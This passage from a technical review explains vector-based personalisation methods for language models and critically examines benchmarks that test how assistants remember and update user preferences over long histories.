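Hao and colleagues chose these values by hand. The low gate for a complaint after a close match is the most debatable, since a note can closely resemble the request and still be the wrong one. But some gate seems necessary. When they recomputed the vectors from saved conversations with the gate fixed at 1, the long-term vectors were five and a half times as long and pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the originals.

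VARS then changes both vectors using a rule adapted from REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta z = \eta \, \frac{g\,(r - b)}{\tau}\,(v_{\text{chosen}} - \mu)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, 0.01 for the long-term vector and 0.05 for the short-term one. The baseline $b$ is a running average of the user's past rewards, so a complaint counts for less if the user complains all the time. The vector $v_{\text{chosen}}$ is the average of the cards that went into the prompt. The vector $\mu$ is the average of all the candidates, with each card weighted by the probability that its score implies:

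$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the tests, controls how strongly these probabilities favour the top scores. The vectors move towards the chosen cards when $r$ is above $b$, and away from them when $r$ is below $b$.

VARS adds $\Delta z$ to the long-term vector. It shrinks the short-term vector by 10 per cent before adding the new step, so ten turns later a correction has about 35 per cent of its original effect on that vector.

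### The same correction, three times

Suppose Hanna asks about her lease, and VARS has three cards to choose from but room for only one. Each card has a vector of two numbers, invented for this example.

| Card | Vector | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: go clause by clause | (1, 0) | −0.7 |
| Forwarded documents: summarise in three sentences | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| Trips: list the cheapest option first | (−1, 0) | −2.0 |

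The summary card has the highest score, so VARS gives it to the model, and Hanna gets three sentences about a twelve-page lease. She tells the assistant to redo it. The reward is −1, and the gate is 0.2 because the card closely resembled the request. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a learning rate of 0.5, a temperature of 1, a baseline fixed at 0, and only the long-term vector, with a weight of 1.

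The base scores imply probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11, so $\mu$ is (0.29, 0.49). Subtracting this from the summary card's vector gives (−0.29, 0.51). The multiplier is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.1$, and Hanna's vector moves from (0, 0) to (0.029, −0.051). The table shows what happens if she makes the same correction repeatedly.

| Corrections so far | Hanna's vector | Contract card | Summary card | Trip card |
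|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.700 | −0.500 | −2.000 |
| 1 | (0.029, −0.051) | −0.671 | −0.551 | −2.029 |
| 2 | (0.060, −0.104) | −0.640 | −0.604 | −2.060 |
| 3 | (0.094, −0.158) | −0.606 | −0.658 | −2.094 |

The third correction puts the contract card ahead of the summary card. VARS never showed the contract card, but moving the user's vector away from the summary card also moves it towards the most likely alternative. With a gate of 0.9, one correction would have been enough.

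The published settings are a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight of 2, which make each correction's effect on the scores 25 times smaller than in the table. The baseline also falls towards −1 as the complaints continue, so each complaint moves the vector less than the last. The long-term vector alone could close only about a third of the gap between the two cards, however often Hanna complained. With the short-term vector as well, the contract card would get ahead after seven or eight identical corrections in one session. The short-term vector resets to zero at the start of the next session, so the summary card is on top again.

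### Can the vector account for the results?

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on MULTISESSIONCOLLAB, the benchmark in which a language model plays users with fixed preferences. The 60 simulated users had an average of 43 preferences, and each took part in 60 sessions of maths or coding. A session timed out if the user and the agent had not finished the task after ten turns. The agent was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

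| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Timeouts (%) | Words from the user (tokens per session) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2 | 26.4 | 193.6 |
| Written reflections after each session | 54.4 | 28.8 | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3 | 29.2 | 232.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 52.4 | 31.4 | 213.7 |
| The same retrieval without the vectors | 52.0 | 44.3 | 188.4 |
| All cards in the prompt | 50.9 | 33.4 | 226.8 |

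VARS solved slightly more tasks than written reflections did, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.276). It had significantly fewer timeouts (p = 0.046) and required significantly less user effort (p = 0.021), though only on one-sided tests. An agent with no memory solved almost as many tasks as either, so most of the success rate probably reflects the model's ability at maths and code.

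The largest gap is with the version that retrieves cards but has no vectors, which timed out in 44.3 per cent of sessions. Hao and colleagues credit the user vectors with the improvement. They say that without vectors, retrieval brings in more irrelevant preferences as the store grows, and the agent then asks needless questions or tries to satisfy every preference at once. But both versions put three retrieved cards in the prompt, so the vectors can only have changed which three cards were chosen.

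The long-term vectors were probably too small to do even that very often. After 60 sessions, their average length was 0.0033. If a card vector has a length of about 1, as in Hanna's example, the largest possible bonus is $2 \times 0.0033 = 0.0066$. That is equivalent to raising a card's estimated relevance from 50 per cent to 50.3 per cent. It can reorder two cards that are almost tied, but swapping cards that the re-ranker scores as equally relevant is unlikely to prevent 18 timeouts in every hundred sessions.

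The vectors also contain little information about who the users are. If they captured preferences, users with similar preferences should have similar vectors, but across all pairs of users the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was close to zero (0.040, p = 0.093). Hao and colleagues point out that the quarter of pairs with the most preferences in common had more similar vectors than the quarter with the fewest (p = 0.021). But the average cosine similarities were 0.012 and −0.027, so the vectors in both groups were nearly at right angles on average. The 1,770 pairs come from only 60 people, so they are not independent, and the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

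The short-term vectors, which learn five times as fast and have a larger weight, may still have made a difference within sessions, but the paper doesn't report their length. A smaller experiment with GPT-4o mini switched the vectors off one at a time, using 10 users and 15 sessions each. Of the 150 sessions, 16 timed out with both vectors and 21 with neither. That difference of about 3 points is much smaller than 18 points, and five sessions could easily be chance.

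In the logs of that smaller experiment, the long-term vectors averaged 0.288 in length, nearly 90 times the average in the main test, after a quarter as many sessions. Vectors that long could certainly reorder cards. The paper doesn't explain the difference in length. Until someone does, the main result is better evidence that the two versions behaved differently than that the user vectors were the cause.

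### Feeding the vector to the model

VARS works with any chat model because only text reaches the model. A language model normally converts each token of a text into an embedding, a vector from a fixed table, before processing it. A soft prompt skips this step and supplies embeddings directly, which need not match any in the table. These embeddings can carry shades of meaning that would take many tokens to write out, but the ones that have a useful effect on the model have to be learned.

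Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, do this learning once, on a group of training users. In the main version of their system, LatentPersonal, a short code for each user scales the parts of a shared adapter, so each person's model runs on slightly different weights. A second version leaves the weights unchanged and uses soft prompts instead. Each user's code has one number for each vector in a shared set of prompt vectors, and the system multiplies each vector by its number before passing it to the model.

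If there are two shared vectors and Hanna's code is (1.5, 0.1), the model receives the first at 1.5 times its usual strength and the second at a tenth. The code can strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared vectors, but it can't add new ones. It is therefore better suited to tendencies that many people share, such as a preference for brevity, than to individual facts, such as where Hanna lives.

To compute a user's code, the frozen language model reads a few of their requests, each with the reply that suited the user. The system averages the model's internal vectors for these examples, and a small network turns the average into the code. In training, the system computes each user's code from some of their examples and measures how well the resulting prompt predicts the others. A penalty pulls every code towards a standard bell curve, which discourages the network from storing accidental details.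 The system can then compute a code for a new user without further training.

The soft-prompt version had mixed results. A judge model scored how well the content of each reply suited the user on a scale of 1 to 10. With one example per user, replies using the code scored 5.76, compared with 5.54 for ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the prompt vectors directly. With eight examples, they scored 5.94, compared with 6.05 for prompt tuning.

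In a test of the adapter version, the user's own code improved the score, but about three-quarters of the gain over the base model came from training that was not specific to the user. The base model scored 3.57, a shared adapter with no personal code scored 5.38, the same system with another user's code scored 5.48, and the system with the user's own code scored 5.95.

Lou and Li's Pref-LSTM tries to keep a vector up to date as a conversation goes on. Lou and Li (2025), in *Dynamic LSTM-based Memory Encoder For Long-term LLM Interactions*, first use a small classifier to decide whether a message reveals a preference. If it does, an encoder turns the exchange into a vector $e$, which the system blends with the stored memory $M_{\text{old}}$:

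$$M_{\text{new}} = e + f \odot (M_{\text{old}} - e)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The forget gate $f$ contains values between 0 and 1, which a trained network computes from the old memory and the new message. If one number in Hanna's memory is 0.8, the new message has −0.4 in the same position and the gate is 0.75, the result is 0.5. This is an exponential moving average, except that the network computes a new weight for each number and each message. A trained projection then turns the memory into one soft-prompt vector.

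The memory did not help the model follow preferences. The soft prompt was mostly noise and often caused the model to end its reply immediately. Lou and Li suggest that they trained for too short a time on conversations with too few preferences, and that adding the vector to every request, relevant or not, may disturb the model. Training seems to be the main problem, since the memory network's accuracy on unseen data stayed around 1 per cent throughout. The classifier worked much better, although it missed a user's emphatic slang "no" to a question about liking Liverpool.

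A soft prompt can turn into noise because nothing keeps a learned vector near embeddings that are meaningful to the model. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, call this semantic drift, and found that prompts initialised with random numbers performed poorly. Their recommender starts the shared prompt from the embeddings of a written instruction, penalises it for moving too far from them, and then adds a vector computed from each user's history. The penalty doesn't cover this personal vector, which could in principle still cause drift.

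*Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) may also address Lou and Li's worry about irrelevant requests. It stores each user as a matrix of slots, which a network shared by all users combines differently for each request, so a question about dinner and one about a lease can produce different soft prompts. On a test of personalised answers, this method beat adapters by up to 8.8 per cent and ordinary prompt tuning by up to 54.4 per cent. On LoCoMo it matched the accuracy of adapters with 120 times fewer trainable parameters.

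### Adjusting the model while it writes

Differential Preference Steering keeps the user's profile in words and strengthens its effect. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which compute how much each earlier token should influence the next one. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a small number of these heads account for most of the profile's influence.

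To find them, the method takes texts that users really wrote, gives the model each user's profile, and switches off one head at a time. A head's score is the average rise in the model's error, $L$, when head $h$ is missing:

$$\text{PCS}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(M_{\setminus h}) - L(M)\,\big]$$

The heads with the highest scores become the "preference heads". When the model writes a reply, it computes the raw scores of all possible next tokens twice, once with these heads ($\ell^{\text{pref}}$) and once without ($\ell^{\text{gen}}$). The method then exaggerates the difference:

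$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell^{\text{pref}} + \gamma\,(\ell^{\text{pref}} - \ell^{\text{gen}})$$

Suppose the model is about to sign off an email for Hanna, who usually writes "Cheers". With the preference heads, "Cheers" scores 2.4 and "Regards" 2.0. Without them, "Cheers" drops to 1.4 and "Regards" stays at 2.0. With $\gamma = 1$, "Cheers" rises to 3.4. If these were the only two options, the probability of "Cheers" would rise from 60 to 80 per cent.

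The method involves no training, but it requires a search for the heads in advance, and different users have almost entirely different ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore group users with similar profiles and search once per group. A new user gets the heads of the nearest group or a mixture of several. The small overlap between users may mean that the model really does use different heads for different people's preferences, or that the search is noisy when it relies on one person's data. The chosen heads did better than random ones in the tests, so they have some effect. But the score has no control for heads that help with all writing, with or without a profile, so some of the "preference heads" may have little to do with preferences.

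The results depend heavily on the task. With Qwen2, the method chose the right tag for a film 39 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the best of three other methods that intervene while the model writes. The titles it produced for scholarly papers shared fewer words with the users' own titles than those from any of the other methods, and this was true for all three models tested. People who compared 100 pairs of news headlines judged that the method matched the user's profile better in 40 cases and its rival in 34, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with others of the same kind, so their tables don't show how much it adds to an ordinary model with the profile in its prompt.

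The extra computation is small for short outputs, between 2 and 6 per cent for 32 tokens. But each output token needs a second calculation, so by the same arithmetic a 1,000-token answer to a 512-token prompt would need about two-thirds more computation.

### Vectors compared with text

A vector's clearest advantage is the space it saves in the prompt. In *UQABench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off with data from the shopping site Taobao. They trained encoders to predict the next item a user would click on, and a small adapter to turn the encoder's output into a single soft-prompt vector. A frozen language model with 3 billion parameters used the vector to answer 7,192 questions about users. For comparison, the same model was given the user's last 20 or 50 clicks as text instead.

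| Input | What did the user click on? | What will they click on next? | What are they interested in? | Overall | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clicks as text | 37.5 | 42.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 | 1,171 |
| 50 clicks as text | 43.3 | 41.4 | 84.3 | 59.3 | 2,498 |
| One vector (best encoder) | 45.7 | 42.4 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 133 |

The vector used about a nineteenth as many tokens as the text of 50 clicks and scored five points lower overall. It lost most of those points on users' interests, especially recent ones, where it scored 64 per cent and the text scored 90. A much larger encoder, with 1.2 billion parameters, raised the vector's overall score to 64.9, higher than either text version.

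The vector was built from more history, though, because the encoder could read up to 512 clicks. When Liu and colleagues limited the encoder to 64 clicks, the vector's score fell to 43.4, about 16 points below the model that read 50 clicks as text. Text therefore worked much better for a similar amount of history. A vector is more useful when the history is too long to paste into the prompt, as with years of clicks. Hanna has much less need of one, because her whole profile takes about twenty tokens.

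The LatentPersonal tests support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared the adapter version with an unmodified model that had the user's examples in its prompt. The figures are the judge's content scores, out of 10, on three sets of test users.

| Test | One example: text | One example: code | Sixteen examples: text | Sixteen examples: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.85 | 5.95 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
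| PRISM | 4.11 | 4.28 | 6.56 | 6.12 |
| PersonaMem | 4.87 | 6.14 | 7.32 | 6.64 |

With one example, the code did better than plain text, partly because the system had already trained on other users from the same test. With sixteen examples, plain text matched or beat the code without any training.

Both forms take up little storage, about a kilobyte for the long-term vector in VARS and 64 bytes for a LatentPersonal code. Most of the storage in VARS goes to the cards, because each card's embedding takes about 16 kilobytes, even though a person could write the preference in one line.

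Hanna can read a note that says "vegetarian" and check whether it is still true, but she can't interpret a vector of 256 numbers. A VARS designer could make her vector partly legible by listing the cards it pushes up or down. A soft prompt can't be listed this way, so the only practical way to find out what it does is to compare the model's output with and without it.

Correcting a vector is harder still. If Hanna says a note is wrong, someone can delete its card in VARS, but feedback about that card has already changed the vector, which will continue to favour similar cards. The long-term vector is a sum of past updates, so a system that logged every update could subtract the relevant ones, but later updates depended on them too. LatentPersonal could drop the misleading example and recompute the code from the rest. Pref-LSTM would have to replay Hanna's whole history, because its gate mixes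 each new message into everything before it. None of the tests above includes a user who asks for a correction, so how well any of these methods would work is unknown.

Unlike written notes, vectors often stop working when the language model is replaced. A soft prompt works only with the model it was trained with, and another model may use embeddings of a different length. Preference heads are also specific to one model, so the search for them must be repeated for each new model. VARS is more portable, because a designer can change the chat model and keep the vectors. But changing the embedding model, or recalculating the 256 directions as the store grows, would make the old user vectors meaningless. The cards would still be usable after either change, since they are text.

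## Does the picture of the user stay accurate as records pile up and preferences change?

Hanna's graph held seven facts after six months, few enough to fit in a prompt. Someone who uses an assistant every day for years will accumulate thousands, many of them out of date. The recall tests hardly cover this problem. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of the questions in LoCoMo and 85 per cent of those in LongMemEval need evidence from no more than two earlier sessions.

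A growing record can lose accuracy in three ways. Unrelated records can interfere with a search. After a year of notes about leases and Portuguese verbs, a search for dinner ideas may no longer return the note about fish. The agent can also fail to replace an old preference, so it keeps finding "vegetarian" and never suggests fish. Or it can fail to combine preferences from different areas of life. If Hanna wants to plan a weekend away with her sister, the agent needs her diet, Marta's nut allergy and the way Hanna likes to travel.

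No single test covers interference, the combining of preferences and their replacement well. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the first two. Memora (Uddin and colleagues), the newest test in the PersonaMem series, the preference chains in *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) concentrate on replacement.

### How much do unrelated records get in the way?

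The ten users in PERMA are simulated, though their profiles come from a dataset of real people. GPT-4o planned a timeline for each user, and a language model then wrote the conversations. The 808 events cover about 20 areas, such as films, flights and shopping, and contain 2,166 preference details. The users reveal these gradually through requests, complaints and corrections.

Liu and colleagues tested each system at three points: before the user had said anything relevant, just after the last relevant session, and at the end of the timeline. The first test measures how well a model guesses without knowing the user. The many sessions between the second and third tests are all about other things, so any drop in accuracy measures interference. The questions are multiple choice, with eight options that differ in whether they complete the task, respect the user's preferences and sound confident.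 Human experts who could see the relevant dialogues chose correctly 97.75 per cent of the time.

Accuracy fell between the second and third points for every memory system. MemOS held up best, but its maker, MemTensor, employs three of the researchers, including one of the two corresponding authors, as well as several of the HaluMem researchers.

The fall seems to be small, however. In a second measurement, Liu and colleagues asked questions after each tenth of the history and counted only those whose subject had already come up. From the halfway point to the end, Mem0's score fell from 67.2 to 65.3 per cent and Memobase's from 70.8 to 68.8. Plain retrieval rose from 72.3 to 73.8, and MemOS from 76.6 to 79.4. With about 140 questions, a two-point change amounts to about three questions, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

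A longer version of the test pads each history with strangers' real conversations, to an average of 116,500 tokens. None of the seven retrieval and memory systems lost more than two points. A Qwen model with a million-token window, which read the whole history, fell from 76.6 to 71.6 per cent. Strangers' chats are probably easy to ignore, though. Hanna's own notes about last year's restaurants would be much harder to tell apart from the note that matters.

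### Old preferences that stay in use

Uddin and colleagues built Memora around ten invented professionals, such as software engineers and designers. In some sessions a simulator has the user add, update or delete a piece of information, and language models turn each session into a dialogue. In the longest version, 63 per cent of these operations are additions, 18 per cent are updates and 19 per cent are deletions. The simulator logs the user's state after every session, so the researchers know what is true at any moment.

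The three kinds of question test remembering, reasoning and recommending. An agent might have to reproduce a project summary with everything the user added later, work out how much of a monthly budget is left after a series of expenses, or suggest a film to somebody whose taste has changed. In the longest version, a question draws on 28 sessions and follows 15 updates or deletions on average.

An ordinary accuracy score checks only whether the right facts appear in the answer. Uddin and colleagues also check whether outdated facts have stayed out of it:

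$$\text{FAMA} = \max\big(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{FAA})\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of required and outdated facts. Suppose Hanna asks for a restaurant. The required facts are that she lives in Lisbon, eats fish and avoids meat, and the outdated ones are that she lives in Leeds and avoids fish, so $\lambda = 2/5 = 0.4$. An answer that reflects all three required facts but also treats her as avoiding fish gets $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If it also treated her as living in Leeds, it would get 0.6, so the penalty is fairly mild.

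The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 100, for histories of a week and of three months.

| System | Remembering: week | Remembering: quarter | Recommending: week | Recommending: quarter | Reasoning: week | Reasoning: quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the history | 25 | 23 | 55 | 53 | 5 | 1 |
| A-Mem | 72 | 41 | 35 | 35 | 2 | 5 |
| LangMem | 71 | 39 | 49 | 34 | 30 | 11 |
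| Mem0 | 40 | 20 | 53 | 38 | 16 | 2 |
| Memobase | 44 | 15 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 1 |

Most of the memory systems recalled far more than GPT-5.2, even though they all answered with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. GPT-5.2 received only as much of the history as fit in its context window, which also explains why its scores hardly change. It probably scored well on recommendation questions largely because many different films can suit one person.

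Uddin and colleagues added up the three kinds of score, for a maximum of 300, with and without the penalty for outdated facts. For the memory systems, the penalty grew from 18 points after a week to 30 after a quarter. For models that read the history themselves, it shrank from 33 to 18 over the same period, because more of the old information no longer fitted in the context window.

They also examined 75 wrong answers by hand. Among the 25 bad recommendations, 16 relied on a preference the user had dropped. In one case, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. By contrast, most of the remembering errors and all 25 reasoning errors came from retrieving only some of the relevant records.

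### From invented users to traces of real ones

The three PersonaMem tests, published over 16 months, became steadily harder to pass by recall alone. The first, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), had 20 invented users who stated their preferences openly in chats with an assistant and sometimes changed them. The 15 models tested had particular trouble with unfamiliar situations and long histories. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) had 1,000 invented users who revealed their preferences only indirectly, through ordinary requests, and sometimes asked the assistant to forget something. Its results suggested that success depended more on reasoning than on handling a longer context. A small model (4 billion parameters) trained for the task beat GPT-5.

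*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started from real behaviour instead. Its 200 users come from a Meta dataset of more than a million likes, comments, skips and other social media actions. GPT-5.5 inferred each user's preferences from these actions, kept those with repeated support, and wrote matching posts, chats and calendar entries. Each history covers 30 days and runs to about 400,000 tokens.

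The Meta dataset still uses synthetic users. To protect privacy, it draws each one from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. An apparent change of taste in one user's history could therefore come from the mix of people in the pool rather than from anyone changing their mind.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7 per cent, when it worked as an agent that searched the history as a set of files. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 when it read the whole history, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 51.5 with a written memory. The overall score also covers tasks such as ranking posts and deciding when to send an unprompted message, so it only roughly measures how well a model knows the user. These are the newest models with scores on any of the tests in this section, and newer ones have come out since August 2026.

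One group of questions checks whether a model stops using a short-term interest after it has expired. If Hanna spent June asking about removal firms, the assistant shouldn't still be bringing them up in October. GPT-5.5 did this best with a text memory, a profile that the model writes and revises as it reads the history. It scored about 80 per cent, compared with 73 when it read the whole history and 57 with notes retrieved by Mem0. Its answers relied on the expired interest in 26 per cent of cases with the text memory and 51 per cent with Mem0. Jiang and colleagues explain that a retrieved fact can match the topic of a question long after it has stopped being true. Agents that searched the files did only moderately well, using the expired interest in 37 to 40 per cent of cases. They could find the evidence but often misjudged whether it still applied.

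Of the 1,554 patterns of interest that Jiang and colleagues followed through the month, 77 per cent were reinforced, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent emerged and about 1 per cent were short bursts. An agent that never revised anything would be right about most interests, which is one reason an average score can hide a failure to update.

### Following a preference through several changes

In many tests, a preference changes only once, but Xu and colleagues extended PersonaMem-v2 so that a preference can change several times. In one of their examples, a user likes strenuous hiking, avoids it after an injury, and takes up gentle walks after recovering. The resulting test, one of three parts of EvoArena, has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated users, each with about 175,000 tokens of conversation. Answering questions about the full sequence of changes requires using between two and ten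 earlier preferences, typically six.

All the models in this part used A-Mem, a system of linked notes. Xu and colleagues then added EvoMem, a log of changes to the notes. When an update revises or overwrites a note, EvoMem saves the text before and after, the reason for the change and the message that caused it. The agent can search this log along with the current notes. The scores are percentages.

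| Model | Questions correct | With the log | Chains fully correct | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 40.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.4 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 38.9 |
| Average of eight models | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

A chain is a group of questions about related preferences, and it counts as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. The 505 questions are split into 313 chains, an average of 1.6 per chain, so many chains must have only one question. The chain scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can follow a long series of changes.

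For questions about a trajectory, the notes held all the necessary evidence 92 per cent of the time, but the answers were right only 47 per cent of the time. Most errors arose after storage, when the agent had to find the relevant notes and draw a conclusion from them. With the log, accuracy on these questions rose by five points. On questions where two preferences compete, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.5 per cent to 28.6, and guessing would score 25. A record of old versions is least useful for conflicts like these, where both statements are true in different circumstances.

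### Changes that nobody announces

Hanna told the assistant that she was eating fish again, but people often mention an event without saying how it changed their preferences. Li and colleagues study this case. In their example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct advice. She tells the assistant about the job but not about her new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant has to choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

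HorizonBench has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8 per cent, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the old preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

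Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so unrelated material did not cause their errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what she wants now are separate abilities.

This seems right, but the benchmark is harsh when a user's history doesn't show their new preference. An assistant can't tell from a new job that somebody has tired of Socratic discussion. Some of the histories contain later remarks that show the new preference, but in the others a careful assistant could at most suspect that the old one was out of date. It would be sensible to ask the user, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking.

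Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, each participant described a planned experience, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts must reflect ordinary inconsistency in how people rate themselves. Most events left most preferences roughly where they were, so an agent that dropped a preference after every piece of news would usually be wrong.

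### Requests that need several preferences at once

In a second kind of PERMA test, a simulated user makes an open request and keeps giving feedback until the reply completes the task and respects all her preferences. The memory systems, which all used GPT-4o-mini to write the replies, satisfied the user at the first attempt 46 to 55 per cent of the time when the request concerned one area of life, and 20 to 33 per cent when it spanned several. After a second attempt, the rates rose to 78 to 83 per cent for one area and 53 to 66 per cent for several.

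Simple probability accounts for much of this, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the systems struggle to combine information across areas. MemOS got 54.8 per cent of single-area requests right at the first attempt. If a request involves two areas and the system has the same, independent chance of success in each, it should satisfy both $0.548^2$, or 30.0 per cent, of the time. The actual figure was 30.6 per cent. For plain retrieval, the same calculation predicts 21.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 20.4 per cent. Combining areas may add no difficulty beyond giving the agent more chances to go wrong.

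The multiple-choice scores support the same conclusion. Kimi K2.5, reading the full history, chose correctly on 95.5 per cent of questions spanning several areas and 88.2 per cent of those about one area. GPT-4o-mini did worse on questions spanning several areas (70.7 per cent) than on those about one (78.0 per cent). A strong model with the full history evidently has little trouble combining preferences, at least when it only has to recognise the best reply.

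An agent with a memory system sees only what the search returns. Liu and colleagues doubled the number of retrieved items from 10 to 20 for these requests. Plain retrieval improved because the extra fragments of dialogue filled in missing details, but most of the memory systems did worse. The stored notes can also lack the preferences a question needs. In EvoArena, the notes contained all the needed preferences for only 56 per cent of questions that combine three, compared with 74 per cent of questions that need just one.

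### Reading the whole history or keeping a record

An alternative to keeping records is to put the user's entire history in the prompt. The table compares the two approaches in cases where the same model used both. The figures are percentages. "Written memory" means MemOS in PERMA and the model's own text memory in PersonaMem-v3.

| Test and model | Whole history | Mem0 | Written memory |
|---|---|---|---|
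| PERMA, GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 68.6 | 81.1 |
| PERMA, long version, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 68.1 | 81.3 |
| PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| PersonaMem-v3, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.7 | not tested | 51.5 |

In the first row, the whole history took about 34,000 tokens per question and MemOS about 700. Plain retrieval of dialogue, with about 930 tokens, scored 70.2. MemOS was the only one of the seven retrieval and memory systems to beat the whole history, and the only one with a tie to the researchers. Several stronger models that read the whole history scored 87 or 88 per cent, but Liu and colleagues paired the memory systems only with GPT-4o-mini, so their test can't show whether MemOS would also help a stronger model. The second row shows a zero because the long histories were more than GPT-4o-mini could handle, and it gave no answers.

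The newer models in PersonaMem-v3 could read the full 400,000-token history, and their scores when they did were close to their scores with a text memory. GPT-5.5 scored four points higher with the full history but used about 80 times as many tokens. Gemini scored higher with the text memory, which also cut its average response time from 29 to 15 seconds. GPT-5.5 took slightly longer to respond with its memory than without.

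The averages hide large differences between tasks. For ordinary personalised replies, GPT-5.5 scored 58 per cent with its text memory and 47 with the whole history, perhaps because a short profile makes the user's main tastes more prominent. When a user wanted to find an old post they only vaguely remembered, it scored 49 per cent with the whole history and 6 with the text memory, since a profile doesn't keep individual posts. An agent that searched the files scored 56 per cent on that task and used about half as many tokens as reading the whole history. This supports the older design of keeping a small profile in the prompt and the full log outside it, provided that the agent searches the log when it needs to.

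Li and colleagues found no advantage in using stored records when users don't state that a preference has changed. Replacing the full history with retrieved passages lowered every model's accuracy, and Mem0 only matched the full history. The conversation about the chief executive's new job doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for her preferred style is unlikely to return that conversation.

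In PersonaMem-v3, both approaches were most accurate when the first evidence for an answer was either very recent or very old, and less accurate in between. Jiang and colleagues point out that the oldest preferences have had the most time to be repeated, which probably explains why accuracy rises again for them. They tried to remove the dip by raising the limit on GPT-5.5's text memory from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. This increased the share of facts that survived later rewriting from 63 to 91 per cent, but the dip in accuracy stayed at 7 to 10 points. Keeping a fact in the profile evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

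### How long is "long-term"?

Few tests use real histories, because the companies that hold the conversations can't simply publish them. *LMEB* (2026) includes REALTALK, which contains 21 days of real dialogue. Two newer studies add to this. *MemUse* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 40 people used an assistant for four months under seven different memory arrangements. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's complete conversations with an AI companion, reworded to hide their identities.

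| Test | Users | History per user |
|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 10 simulated | About 80 events and 34,000 tokens, or 116,500 in the long version |
| Memora | 10 simulated | 155 sessions in a week, 615 in a month or 1,991 in a quarter |
| PersonaMem-v3 | 200 synthetic, from pooled real activity | 30 days, about 400,000 tokens |
| EvoArena, preferences | 10 simulated | About 600 messages, 175,000 tokens |
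| HorizonBench | 360 simulated | Six months, 4,300 turns, 163,000 tokens |
| MemUse | 40 real | Four months, 47 sessions |
| RealCompanion | 10 real | 36 to 120 days, 115 to 12,627 messages |

Only 50 of these 640 users are real people, and none of the histories reaches a year. Memora's simulated users also hold about 22 sessions a day, while the real people in MemUse held one every two or three days. Memora is therefore a better test of a very full record than of a long relationship. The Memora paper defends simulation as a lower bound on difficulty, arguing that systems that fail under controlled conditions are unlikely to cope with real users, who contradict themselves and leave changes unstated.

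The real conversations suggest a different difficulty, because few messages depend on the past. In a random sample of messages from RealCompanion, only 3.4 per cent depended on anything outside the current thread. When an earlier message did matter, it was typically more than 2,000 messages back. An agent that looked only at the latest messages would find what it needed 95.9 per cent of the time overall, but only 2.2 per cent when the relevant message was far back. A test that averaged over all messages would therefore give nearly full marks to an agent with no long-term memory.

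Recall over months of real use varies widely with the design of the memory. Across the seven memory designs in MemUse, agents answered between 19.7 and 70.1 per cent of direct questions correctly.

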